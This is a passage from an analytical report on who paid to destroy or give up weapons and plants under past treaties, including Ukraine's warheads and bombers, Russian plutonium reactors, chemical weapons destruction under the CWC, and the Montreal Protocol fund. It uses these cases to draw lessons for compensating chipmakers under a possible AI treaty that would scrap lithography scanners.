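The parts may still be worth something. Lasers, lenses and the precision stages that carry the wafer can serve as spares for other machines of the same type, and manufacturers already refurbish old scanners. If a treaty removed half the world's scanners of one type, owners of the rest might pay well for parts, but if it removed all of them, parts that fit nothing else would fetch little more than their scrap value.

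### Ukraine's warheads for reactor fuel

Ukraine was the first owner to demand a share of the uranium money. In 1991 it inherited some 1,900 long-range warheads and about 2,500 tactical (short-range) ones. In *The Trilateral Process*, the former American diplomat Pifer (2011) describes a meeting shortly after independence at which Ukrainian officers and officials worked out what keeping a nuclear force would involve. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life by the late 1990s. Replacing them would require an industry that Ukraine did not have and would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government did not publish this conclusion, possibly because that would have weakened its bargaining position.

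Ukraine was therefore negotiating over an asset it could not afford to keep and two much richer or stronger governments badly wanted removed. It asked for security guarantees, payment for the uranium, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and a say in how the destruction was done. Nunn–Lugar money could cover the demolition. American officials suggested that Russia pay for the uranium by cancelling some of Ukraine's gas debt, but the Russians preferred to pay in fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations.

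Ukrainian and Russian negotiators worked out most of the valuation themselves in 1993. Russia would dismantle the warheads and send Ukraine fuel rods containing as much low-enriched uranium as the warheads' uranium would yield, less an amount to cover the cost of diluting it and making the rods. The two presidents confirmed the deal at Massandra, Crimea, in September, but it collapsed almost immediately amid complaints in Kyiv that Ukraine had given up too much and Russian accusations that Ukraine had altered the text. The United States then joined the talks, and on 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement, which kept the fuel formula.

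The statement gave no dollar value for the fuel, but the American contract allows a rough estimate. At Sputnik's average of 25 kilograms of weapons uranium per warhead, Ukraine's 1,900 long-range warheads held about 47.5 tonnes, enough to make about 1,425 tonnes of fuel. At $780 a kilogram, the fuel would be worth about $1.1 billion before Russia's deductions.

The fuel deliveries appear to have been worth about $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ukraine's power stations needed $300 million to $350 million of fuel a year, and nearly 80 percent of the Russian fuel that arrived from 1994 to 1997 counted as compensation for warheads. That suggests about $240 million to $280 million a year for a little over three years. The true figure may be lower, since the power stations did not always get all the fuel they needed. Both estimates are crude, but close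 enough to suggest that Ukraine received something near the market value of its uranium.

### Did the fuel arrive?

Neither Russia nor Ukraine trusted the other to deliver second, so the annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) required first deliveries from both within ten months. Russia would supply fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor, containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian representatives would watch the dismantling. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of cash to make the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million and deducted the sum from later payments under the uranium purchase. That purchase, itself a disarmament deal, thus helped finance the exchange with Ukraine at almost no extra cost to the American budget.

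Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads in March 1994. The first fuel shipment was a train with 120 assemblies for Chernobyl, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fuels Chernobyl*. By Russia's count, it had delivered 249 assemblies by November, more than the plan required. Ukrainian officials complained that the fuel came late and was substandard, and one minister claimed it yielded 25 percent less energy than foreign fuel sold at almost the same price. A Russian official denied that deliveries were falling short. In April 1996 Ukraine's nuclear agency reported that no fuel rods had arrived that year. Even so, the last two trainloads of warheads left on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline.

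The tactical warheads needed a different arrangement, because Ukraine had already sent them to Russia in 1992 without payment and asked for compensation only afterwards. Russia was willing to write off some gas debt but not to admit it publicly, because it feared that other former Soviet republics would make the same claim. The three presidents therefore put the promise in private letters, and within weeks Russia and Ukraine had agreed on a write-off of $400 million to $520 million. Pifer reports that Strobe Talbott, the American negotiator, had pointed out to the Russians that they were unlikely to collect the debt anyway. The write-off therefore cost Russia less than its face value, and was perhaps worth less to Ukraine too. In May 1996 a quarrel over it nearly held up the last warhead shipments, which shows how much Ukraine gained by keeping some warheads until the end.

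The fuel credit ran out in the summer of 1997. Kudrik (1997), writing for Bellona, put the cost of buying fuel after that at about $300 million a year. To prepare for this, Ukraine had planned to pay part of the income from electricity made with the free fuel into a fund for building a domestic fuel industry. The fund was expected to reach about $800 million, but only a fraction was paid in, and currency devaluation shrank it further. Customers often did not pay their electricity bills, which left the power stations unable to buy fuel. By mid-1999 fuel shortages had reportedly shut seven of the country's fourteen reactors.

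Fuel was a good form of payment in that Ukraine would have had to buy it anyway, so a dollar's worth was worth almost a dollar to it. But the fuel lasted only about three years, and then Ukraine had to buy its own again. A chipmaker that gave up a machine with ten years of work left in it for a few years of free electricity or materials would have the same problem. The compensation would need to last as long as the lost earnings, or be large enough at the start for the owner to invest it, with better safeguards than Ukraine's fund had.

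Ukraine also wanted security, which reactor fuel could not provide. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees", because a guarantee would imply a binding promise like the one NATO allies have. In December 1994 the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, agreeing to respect Ukraine's independence and borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Valuing Ukraine's bargain by the uranium alone leaves out this loss of security, although it is far from clear that Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal long enough to prevent it.

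### Bombers for gas debt

Russia insisted that it owned the warheads but accepted that the bombers and missiles in Ukraine were Ukrainian. Pifer notes that this spared Russia the cost of destroying the bombers and missiles. Ukraine had 44 long-range bombers (19 supersonic Tu-160s and 25 propeller-driven Tu-95s) and spent five years trying to sell them to Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ukraine Bomber Decommissioning and Transfer Chronology* (2005) collects press reports of the prices. The table gives these prices per aircraft on offer.

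| Date | Price | Per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| May 1994 | Ukraine asks $8 billion for its bombers | about $180 million |
| Before March 1995 | Ukraine asks $800 million | about $18 million |
| Mid-March 1995 | Russia offers $75 million | about $1.7 million |
| Late March 1995 | Provisional deal for $192.6 million of gas debt | about $4.4 million |
| November 1999 | Final deal for 11 bombers, with missiles, for $285 million of gas debt | about $26 million |

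The earlier deals fell through, partly because of a quarrel over dividing the Soviet Black Sea Fleet. Meanwhile the aircraft deteriorated, and by April 1995 only four of each type could fly. Russia lost interest later that year. It reopened the talks in April 1999, possibly because of the Kosovo war, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Ukraine asked for $75 million a bomber and settled for $25 million, plus $10 million for the missiles that went with them. For eight Tu-160s and three Tu-95s, that makes

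(11 × $25 million) + $10 million = $285 million.

Flight International also put this at about a third of what Ukraine had wanted. The Kyiv Independent gives $275 million, the price of the aircraft without the missiles, and calls it 10 percent of the assets' real value. The implied total of $2.75 billion could be right as the cost of building new ones, but it looks too high as a resale price, since Russia was the only air force likely to buy. In April 1999 Ukraine hoped to sell three Tu-160s, with spare parts, to an American company that planned to launch satellites from them. The price was $20 million, or less than $7 million each, and Russia objected that the START treaty did not allow the conversion. Without a rival buyer, Ukraine's bargaining power depended on how badly Russia wanted the aircraft in a given year.

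Russia got its bombers, but the Ukrainian defence ministry, which had given them up, was slow to receive its payment. Russia had cancelled a debt owed by Naftohaz, the state gas company, and Naftohaz was to pay the ministry $270 million in return. By August 2001 it had paid $170 million, and the ministry was considering arbitration over the remaining $100 million, or forgiving it in exchange for lower utility debts. If a government accepted debt relief as compensation for a chipmaker's scanners, whoever owed the debt would likewise need to pay the chipmaker.

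Ukraine scrapped most of the other bombers under Nunn–Lugar. The United States spent $13 million destroying 38 of them and 483 cruise missiles, which comes to at most about $340,000 per bomber. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Eliminates Last of Its Strategic Bombers* says the last one was scrapped in May 2001. A bomber that Russia would take was worth more than seventy times what the United States paid to destroy one, although Russia had presumably picked the best.

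That difference in price tempted Ukraine to sell more. In July 2000 there were reports of talks to give Russia another ten bombers in exchange for debt relief, which at the 1999 price would have been worth $250 million. Ukraine denied the talks and announced that it would scrap the aircraft. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that the decision may have been influenced by American reminders that Washington would stop paying for dismantling if the bombers went to Russia. If so, Ukraine gave up debt relief worth much more than the aid, presumably because it also valued relations with Washington.

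Russia put the eleven bombers it bought into service and has since used them against Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent describes an investigation by the broadcaster RFE/RL that traced the aircraft by their old serial numbers. An earlier investigation found that Russia had also fired the transferred missiles at Ukraine.

START and the deal both counted a transfer to Russia as removing the bombers from Ukraine. Under a treaty meant to reduce the world's stock of a machine, a transfer would not count as a reduction. The highest bidder for a working scanner will usually be someone who intends to run it. If owners may choose between scrapping and selling, a scrapping payment has to exceed the resale price. A treaty that closes the resale market to avoid this takes away much of the scanner's value to its owner, which strengthens the claim for compensation.

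### Reactors that heated cities

In the mid-1990s Russia still ran three reactors built to make plutonium for weapons, two at Seversk, near Tomsk, and one at Zheleznogorsk, near Krasnoyarsk. It already had far more plutonium than it needed. But the reactors also supplied heat and electricity to the surrounding areas, and turning them off would have left homes without heating in the Siberian winter.

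The reactors could not easily supply heat without also producing plutonium. Some of their uranium fuel turned into plutonium as they ran, and the spent fuel corroded in storage, so Russia had to dissolve it and separate the plutonium. The three reactors together made about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year.

In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed that the reactors would close by 2000, with American help in finding other sources of energy. In 1997 they agreed to convert the reactor cores so that they produced little weapons-grade plutonium. Russia would keep the plutonium it made in the meantime out of weapons and let Americans monitor it. The conversion proved expensive and raised safety concerns, and the governments dropped it. In 2003 they agreed instead to replace the reactors with fossil-fuel plants. The United States would pay to refurbish an existing coal-fired plant at Seversk and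 to complete one for Zheleznogorsk. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* lists the project among the Department of Energy's programmes in Russia.

The first American estimate for replacing the reactors at both sites was a little under half a billion dollars, and it roughly doubled within a few years. Russia shut the two Seversk reactors in April and June 2008, eight years after the original date, and the one at Zheleznogorsk in April 2010, ten years after it. At 0.4 tonnes per reactor per year, they made about 10 tonnes of extra plutonium during the delay. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) gives 8 kilograms as enough for a weapon, so the extra plutonium would supply more than a thousand bombs, although Russia had promised not to use it for any.

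Other governments contributed little. Britain and Canada were among those that gave money for Zheleznogorsk. GAO found that seven countries gave about $47.1 million to three of the Department of Energy's nonproliferation programmes between 2006 and 2010. That was about 1 percent of what Congress provided for the four programmes allowed to accept such gifts. GAO could not establish how much the recipient countries had spent themselves, because the department did not systematically record it.

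The reactors had almost no book or resale value. They were old, their main product had no use, and any buyer would have had to take on the cost of cleaning them up. Russia could not have accepted an offer based on that value. The United States had to replace the service the reactors provided before it could expect them to close, so the cost depended on that service.

Replacing a service can also overpay the owner. If a reactor had ten years left to run and the new plant would last forty, the owner would gain thirty extra years of heating. A careful payer would ask the owner to cover the cost of those extra years, as insurers do when they deduct for wear. This would have been hard to enforce in Siberia, because Russia could keep the reactors running until it was satisfied with the replacement.

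The scanners most like these reactors are older DUV machines that print chips for cars, medical equipment and power grids. Their book value may be close to zero after fifteen years, but the owner's customers would still need the chips. A payer could offer the owner a replacement machine too crude to print any layer of an AI chip, provided it could print the customers' designs. No such substitute exists for making the most advanced phone and computer processors, so the payer would have to compensate the owner for lost earnings.

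Timing would also be a problem. New chip production takes years to build and longer to qualify with customers such as carmakers, who test chips thoroughly before using them. If a treaty let owners keep their scanners until replacement production was working, it would need inspectors in the fabs throughout, and owners would have little reason to hurry.

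## Chemical weapons: the owner must pay, and others often did

Governments negotiated who would pay separately for each of the uranium, bomber and reactor deals. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which came into force in April 1997, set the same terms for every member. It bans chemical weapons, gives each member ten years to destroy what it has, and makes the owner pay. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, watch the work. An AI treaty could copy the owner-pays rule in a single sentence, and the CWC's members have had almost thirty years to find out how well it works.

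### What the treaty requires

Under Article IV, paragraph 16, each member "shall meet the costs of destruction of chemical weapons it is obliged to destroy". It also pays for the inspections, "unless the Executive Council decides otherwise". The negotiators meant this exception for cases where two countries inspect each other under their own agreement. The Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 member states, can then limit the OPCW to a lighter check, and all members share the cost of that check on the scale the United Nations uses for its dues. Article V, paragraph 19 applies the same rules to the factories that made the weapons.

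The rule therefore makes the owner pay for destruction and verification, with no compensation for the asset's value or lost earnings. This is no hardship for a state giving up nerve gas, which has no lawful buyer. A chemical factory may be worth something, but Kelle (2007) explains in *From Paper to Reality* that a member may convert a former weapons factory to a permitted use instead of destroying it, so the owner keeps part of the plant's value.

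The rule also binds only states, so a private company that lost a plant would have to claim compensation from its government under domestic law. The rule does not forbid gifts toward the cost, and Article IV calls for members to cooperate with other members that want help with methods of destruction.

The owner has to reimburse the OPCW for its inspectors' time, but the wording left room for argument, and members spent the first three annual conferences debating what an inspector's day costs. The United States and Russia, which had most of the weapons and would receive most of the bills, wanted a low figure and got one. The OPCW divides an inspector's yearly base salary by 365 days instead of by the number of days worked. On a hypothetical salary of €73,000, that comes to €200 a day. Dividing by 220 working days would give about €332, so the owner pays roughly 60 percent of what the day costs.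 The owner also pays for eight days of planning and report-writing for each inspection of a destruction plant, and ten for each inspection of a store or factory.

Inspection costs that the owner didn't reimburse fell on the OPCW's regular budget, to which every member contributes. These sums were, as Kelle says, almost negligible beside the cost of destroying the weapons. But relying on reimbursement made the inspectors' income depend on the states they inspected, and by 2001 Russia had failed to pay for inspections of its depots and former factories. Tucker writes in *Russia's New Plan For Chemical Weapons Destruction* that this helped cause a budget crisis that threatened a major cut in inspections. A treaty could avoid the problem by collecting inspection fees before the work starts.

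### Weapons left in another country

When Japan surrendered in 1945, its army left large numbers of chemical shells and bombs in China. Under the ordinary rule China would have had to pay to destroy them, so the CWC has a separate rule for chemical weapons that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without its consent. The state that abandoned the weapons must provide all the money, experts and equipment, and the host only has to cooperate. If nobody can tell who left the weapons, or the state that left them has not joined the treaty, the host can ask the OPCW and other members for help.

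Japan and China signed a memorandum on the work in 1999. The largest site is Haerbaling, in the north-eastern province of Jilin, where Japan estimated that more than 300,000 munitions were buried. Crews dig them up largely by hand, X-ray them to identify the contents and destroy them in furnaces or blast chambers. The original deadline was 2007, and the current plan for Haerbaling runs to 2027. Japan has probably spent well over $1 billion so far.

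Cost is easier to assign here than in most disarmament because the treaty bases it on responsibility, regardless of possession. Neither responsibility nor possession is a very good basis for deciding who should pay to scrap a scanner. A chipmaker bought its machines lawfully, often with a subsidy from the same government that would now want them scrapped, and has done nothing that would justify leaving it with the loss.

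### Russia's 40,000 tonnes

When Russia ratified the CWC in November 1997, it had the world's largest stockpile of chemical agents, 39,967 tonnes, and could not pay to destroy it. Tucker gives an estimate from the time that destruction would cost roughly $7 billion. The ratification vote in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, included a pledge by President Yeltsin to find foreign help with about 20 percent of the cost.

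About four-fifths of the stockpile was nerve agent, which can kill with a few drops. One of the seven depots, near the Siberian town of Shchuch'ye, kept 1.9 million artillery shells and about 600 missile and rocket warheads in sheds of wood and corrugated iron. Badly paid guards watched over them. Senator Lugar warned that three of the smaller shells would fit in a briefcase. Nobody had reported a theft of chemical munitions, but insiders had helped steal conventional weapons from other Russian bases.

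In 1996 the United States agreed to spend $888 million over ten years, under the Nunn–Lugar programme, on a destruction plant at Shchuch'ye. The depot there held 5,460 tonnes of nerve agent, nearly 14 percent of Russia's stockpile, and $888 million was about 13 percent of the $7 billion cost of the whole job. In effect the Americans offered to pay that depot's share, although they expected Russia to run the plant at its own expense.

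Then the two sides argued about how and where to destroy the weapons. Harold Smith, who oversaw the Pentagon's chemical defence programmes until January 1998, describes the dispute in the Arms Control Association's *Funding CW Demilitarization in Russia*. The United States had spent more than a decade and almost $2 billion developing high-temperature incinerators, and offered the design free. Russia insisted on its own process, which it had tried only in the laboratory. Workers would drain the shells, neutralise the agent with other chemicals, mix the result with bitumen (a kind of tar) and store it in drums. The Americans agreed to test this, which took time and money. At first Russia would not supply samples of its agents, so an army laboratory in Maryland had to make copies.

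The Americans had also hoped to begin with the weapons that could do the most damage at long range, at a depot with good transport and power. Russia offered Shchuch'ye, the most remote of the nerve-agent depots. Smith suggests three possible reasons. Russia may have wanted to keep an untried process far from cities for safety. The Russian army may have been stalling, as some Americans suspected, though Smith thinks this unlikely. Or Russia may have wanted American money spent where infrastructure was poorest, since the roads, power lines and hospitals would remain after the weapons had gone. Congress noticed that Russia's requests extended to day-care centres. A payer who promises to cover whatever one site costs gives the owner a reason to offer its most expensive site.

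The two governments settled this by dividing the costs at the plant's fence. The United States would pay for everything inside it and for the industrial services outside that the plant needed. Russia would pay for the town's housing, water, gas and electricity, at an estimated $300 million to $400 million. This spending was meant to win local consent, which the authorities needed to build the plant. Protests had already prevented Russia from ever using a demonstration plant at Chapayevsk.

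### Congress stops the money

Congress cut the plant's funding from the defence budgets for 2000 and 2001. Some opponents argued that the weapons at Shchuch'ye endangered the Russian environment more than American security. Others wanted Russia and other countries to contribute more first. By then the United States had supplied about $229 million for design and preparation. The Pentagon could still use up to $88.4 million left over from 1999 to clear the site, but could not start building.

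The freeze continued because nobody had an incentive to commit first. According to Tucker, Russia could not afford the programme without foreign donors, and the donors would not give much until Russia showed that it was serious. The Senate's conditions for releasing the money included substantial investment by both Russia and Europe, while some European offers depended on continued US leadership.

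Russia moved first, raising its yearly spending on chemical disarmament six-fold in 2001, to about $106 million, of which $25 million was for Shchuch'ye. It had already transferred the work from the army to a civilian agency, which American officials found far easier to deal with. The agency proposed cutting the cost by 30 to 50 percent, mostly by building three full or pilot destruction plants instead of the seven planned earlier, and moving some of the weapons by rail. Kelle confirms that Russia designed the 2001 plan partly to satisfy Congress.

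European countries and Canada together gave or promised less than a tenth of the American pledge. Germany had given about $50 million for a pilot plant at Gorny, in the Volga region, to destroy mustard gas and similar agents. Britain promised $11 million to $12 million over three years, Italy $7.15 million, and Canada $250,000.

Congress eventually let the president waive the conditions Russia had not met, and construction of the main building began in 2003. The plant opened in 2009, by which time the American share of the cost had grown to about $1 billion. The cheaper German-funded plant at Gorny had started operating in 2002.

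### Who paid for the Russian programme in the end

Russia missed the treaty's first target, to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous weapons by April 2000, and then the 20 percent target for 2002. By late 2006 it had destroyed about 16 percent. For that figure, Russia counted agent as destroyed once it had neutralised it, before disposing of the toxic waste left behind. Other members came to accept this method, partly, in Kelle's account, because it would probably let Russia meet its postponed 20 percent target in April 2007.

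Progress then became much faster. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*, reports that Russia had eliminated about 30 percent of the stockpile by 2009 and 85 percent by 2015. It finished on 27 September 2017, ten years after the original deadline. The last plant was at Kizner, though the 2001 plan had been to send Kizner's weapons by rail to Shchuch'ye.

Russian state media put the country's own spending above $5 billion. The American contribution was about $1 billion, and Germany, Britain, Italy, Canada and others added several hundred million dollars. No exact total for the donors exists, but $1.5 billion to $2 billion is a reasonable range, which makes Russia's share

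5 ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 71 percent to 5 ÷ (5 + 1.5) ≈ 77 percent.

The $5 billion figure comes from the Russian government, which had reason to emphasise its own effort, and the exchange rate moved a great deal over those years. Still, the resulting share is not far from the 80 percent that the Duma in 1997 expected Russia to pay. The treaty required Russia to pay for destroying its own weapons, and it paid most of the cost, though not all.

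### The arguments over sharing the cost

Donors and critics made four main arguments about who ought to pay, and the Russian case allows a rough test of each.

One argument for outside funding was that the weapons endangered everybody. Sergei Kiriyenko, a former prime minister who ran Russia's commission on chemical disarmament, told donors in 2001 that the world's stockpiles were "a common problem". Smith argued more narrowly that the countries most threatened should pay, above all those near Russia's borders. By that argument Europe should have paid more than the United States, but by the late 1990s all the donors other than the United States had set aside less than $20 million. Because the danger was shared, each government had a reason to want the weapons gone but also a reason to wait for another to pay. A joint pledge by the Group of Eight in 2002, which covered chemical as well as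 nuclear weapons, helped.

Ability to pay was a better guide. Russia's economy was shrinking, and the rouble collapsed in August 1998. Smith pointed out that money spent on dismantling, unlike money spent on a factory, could not earn a return. As Russia's finances recovered, its spending rose and the work sped up, and it finished the job after American help for chemical weapons had ended in 2013. That is roughly what one would expect if lack of money had been the main obstacle.

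Russia's delay had causes besides a lack of money. Tucker attributes the three years of inaction after ratification partly to squabbling among the three government bodies in charge. The United States, which could easily afford the work, was slower than Russia. Its estimate of the cost of destroying its 28,575 tonnes rose from $1.7 billion in 1985 to $15.7 billion in the late 1990s, and it finished only in 2023. Local opposition to incinerators caused some of the delay. An expert quoted by Sanders-Zakre also blamed the explosives still inside many American munitions, which made them dangerous to take apart.

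The objection that weighed most in Congress was that aid rewards possession. Critics argued that a country that had made 40,000 tonnes of poison should clean it up itself, and that paying would teach other countries to expect the same help. Russia's conduct gave this objection some support. It sought extra benefits at Shchuch'ye, and it put much more of its own money into the programme only after Congress stopped paying. But the reward was small, because a donor that pays for destruction leaves the owner with no weapon and no cash. A state would therefore gain nothing by acquiring weapons in order to have them destroyed, and none of the six states that had declared stockpiles by 2007 appears to have built one for that purpose.

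The same reassurance would not apply to a programme that paid the full value of a scanner. If the price were too generous, it would bring back the problem with Krueger's mark-up for surrendered chips. Such a programme would need a cut-off date, so that machines ordered after the treaty was in prospect did not qualify.

Donors paid because they wanted the weapons destroyed quickly. Old shells leak and might be stolen, and each missed deadline made the treaty less credible to countries thinking of breaking it. The Pentagon accepted a slower technology and a poorer site to start sooner, but Congress undercut this by withholding the construction money for two years to make others pay. Congress got some of what it wanted. The plant was due to begin work in 2005 and opened four years late, partly because of the freeze. A payer in a hurry has little leverage over an owner who is not, and using that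 leverage causes more delay.

### Albania and Libya

Owners paid most of the cost of destroying most chemical weapons, measured by the amount of chemical agent. The table shows the declared stockpiles with a reasonably clear record.

| State | Chemical agent declared (tonnes) | Who paid for most of it | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 39,967 | Russia | 2017 |
| United States | 28,575 | United States | 2023 |
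| India | about 1,000 | India | 2009 |
| South Korea | about 600 | South Korea | 2008 |
| Syria | about 1,300, mostly ingredients | Donors | 2016 for the declared stock |
| Libya | 23.6, plus ingredients | Libya at first, then donors | 2018 |
| Albania | 16 | United States | 2007 |

Albania, Libya and Syria together declared about 2 percent of the total. The rule gave way almost completely only where the stockpile was small.

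Albania reported its 16 tonnes of chemical agent in April 2003. The communist government had acquired it in the 1970s, and its successors found it in a mountain bunker near the capital. Albania was one of the poorest countries in Europe and had no plant that could destroy it. Congress had just allowed Nunn–Lugar money to be spent outside the former Soviet Union, and in 2004 President George W. Bush authorised $20 million, and more followed. A contractor shipped in a mobile incinerator, and the work ended in July 2007.

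At $20 million, the cost works out at no less than

$20 million ÷ 16 tonnes = $1.25 million per tonne,

about seven times the estimate of $175,000 a tonne for Russia in 2001. A plant has to arrive, pass its tests and leave again whether it burns 16 tonnes or 16,000. For a small country the bill can be impossible, and for a rich donor it is trivial. The same pattern could appear with scanners if a country owned only a handful of them and had to pay for specialist crews and inspectors to visit.

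The United States paid for the work and hired the contractor, but Albania alone remained legally responsible for destroying its chemical weapons on time. The work ran a few weeks past the treaty's deadline of 29 April 2007, and the OPCW's Executive Council found Albania in technical breach, as Kelle records.

Libya was different because it had oil money. It gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, joined the CWC early the next year and declared 23.62 tonnes of mustard agent. In 2006 the United States agreed to pay three-quarters of the estimated $60 million cost of destruction, and Libya agreed to pay the rest. Libya cancelled the contract in June 2007 because it disliked the terms on liability, finance and ownership of the plant. It then hired an Italian company itself, and destruction began in 2010.

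The 2011 uprising interrupted the work when it was about half done. The new government found chemical shells that Muammar Gaddafi's regime had never declared, and the United States and Germany helped destroy them by early 2014. About 500 tonnes of ingredients remained at an inland site while militias and Islamic State fighters fought over the coast. Libya asked for help, and in 2016 the UN Security Council authorised other states to take the chemicals away. A Danish ship carried them to Germany, where a government plant finished destroying them in January 2018.

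Libya was able to pay. Outsiders stepped in because it had lost control of the territory, and they worried more about somebody else taking the chemicals than about enforcing the rule that the owner must pay.

### Syria, 2013 to 2014

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed a plan with Russia for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the CWC on 14 September. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set a much shorter timetable than the treaty's and asked members to contribute money voluntarily. The Security Council endorsed the plan the same day and authorised other states to take the weapons out of Syria, which the CWC would otherwise have forbidden.

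Syria said it could not pay to destroy its chemical weapons. This was plausible during a civil war, though a government that could afford the war could presumably have afforded part of the disposal. Few donors wanted to dispute the claim, because every month of argument left sarin ingredients in a country where several armies were fighting.

OPCW members paid more than €48 million in 2013 and 2014 into a fund for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. They also gave ships, equipment and facilities, which that total excludes. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals from the port of Latakia, and the American vessel Cape Ray neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States handled the rest. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, nine months after it joined the treaty, which was less time than Russia had taken to agree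 with the United States on a destruction process.

The Syrian case is the best evidence that paying can speed up destruction, but two things made it easier. Most of the stockpile was chemicals in tanks, which workers could pump out and ship without dismantling shells. The threat of force also gave Syria a reason to hurry that payment could not have given it.

Donors paid to remove the chemical weapons stockpile that Syria declared, but they could not pay to remove weapons that its government denied having. Koblentz (2026) notes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons after 2014. Donors would face a similar problem with a country that hid scanners, although a scanner would be much harder to hide than a barrel of chemicals.

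### What remains in Syria, and who is paying for it

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government inherited the duty to declare and destroy whatever he had left, because a change of government does not cancel a state's obligations. The owner-pays rule has no exception for new rulers who fought the regime that built the weapons, but in practice donors have made one.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, shows the size of the task. Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all 27 factories that Syria had declared. But more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared might have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited just over 20 of them. Of 26 questions about Syria's original declaration, 19 remained open. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some items may be impossible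 to recover, since 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo.

In November 2025 the OPCW listed what Syria lacked, from protective gear and transport to trained staff. Over the years, 34 countries and the European Union had given or promised €64.3 million to the OPCW's separate fund for its missions in Syria. In May 2026 the fund had €15.8 million available or expected for the year. The OPCW asked for another €1 million for 2026 and €12.5 million for 2027 to pay for its own operations and to train and support the Syrian authorities. Under the treaty's ordinary rule, Syria would have had to pay much of that itself.

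Some of the money had come the previous winter. Germany contributed €2 million on 15 December 2025, according to the German Foreign Office. Two days later the European Union announced a further €4.45 million, The New Region reported in *EU bolsters OPCW efforts to dismantle Assad-era chemical weapons in Syria* (2025). In March 2026 Germany urged other donors to cover the fund's needs for both years. That summer the Executive Council restored Syria's treaty rights, which members had suspended in 2021. Weeks later Syria destroyed chemical weapons under OPCW supervision for the first time since 2014. It destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

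*Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria* (Hadawe, 2026) lists three more gifts that autumn: €585,000 from Britain in September, just over €800,000 from Denmark in early November and €1.4 million from Germany on 20 November. These come to about €2.8 million, or a fifth of the €13.5 million the OPCW had requested in May. The gap may have narrowed by less, because the OPCW's €15.8 million already included grants it expected soon.

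The United States paid to destroy Albania's chemical weapons and gave more than any other donor in Russia, but Koblentz reports that it has stopped funding the search for chemical weapons and their destruction. It has also fallen behind with its regular dues to the OPCW. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its yearly budget of €83 million, about €21 million, largely because the United States, its biggest contributor, had not paid in full. This shortfall was more than the total the OPCW had requested for Syria.

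Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new director-general, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the organisation may have to suspend its destruction work in Syria. Donations had covered the costs of an owner who could not pay, but they were too small to replace a missing member's contribution.

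## The ozone treaty: a common fund pays firms to destroy CFC plants

Since 1991, rich members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, have paid into a common fund on a fixed scale, whereas donors to chemical disarmament gave when they chose to. The fund has paid factories in poorer countries to stop making banned chemicals and to destroy the equipment that made them. These civilian factories still earned money, so their owners wanted much more than the cost of demolition.

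The treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that were used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam and that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Industrialised countries had to stop making them by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

The fund paid nothing to factories in industrialised countries, although they made about 908,000 of the world's 1.07 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. Their governments regulated output down to almost nothing, according to TEAP (2019), a report by the treaty's expert panel on technology and economics. The United States, however, gave its existing manufacturers a shrinking stock of tradable production rights, which pushed up the price of the CFCs they could still sell. From 1990 Congress taxed CFCs, partly to recover this windfall.

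### Who pays and who may draw

The industrialised members pay into the Multilateral Fund in proportion to their shares of the United Nations budget, and no country pays more than 22 percent. For example, if the contributors together pay 70 percent of the UN budget, a country that pays 3.5 percent of that budget provides 5 percent of the Fund. Each contributor can spend up to a fifth of its contribution on approved projects that it runs itself. Between 1991 and 2005 the Fund received about $2 billion from 49 countries.

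A developing country could draw on the Fund, whatever its income, if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. South Korea and Singapore qualified but promised not to ask for money, while China, the world's second-largest economy, still receives grants.

A committee with seven members from each side approves the spending, and a decision needs a majority on both sides. The World Bank and three UN agencies then carry out the projects. Multilateral Fund (2014), a booklet on the Fund's history, credits this separation with keeping project reviews rigorous and evaluations impartial.

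The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs that a country or company bears because of the treaty, after subtracting any savings. The word "agreed" matters because the committee and the country have to negotiate the figure. Take an invented refrigerator factory that switches to a new coolant. It spends $500,000 on equipment and pays $60,000 a year more for the coolant, but saves $20,000 a year on electricity. If the committee agrees to cover two years of running costs, the grant is

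$500,000 + 2 × ($60,000 − $20,000) = $580,000.

If the new equipment could make twice as many refrigerators, the owner had to pay for the extra capacity. The Fund could insist on this because it applied the same rules to thousands of projects. Such a requirement would have been hard to enforce in Siberia.

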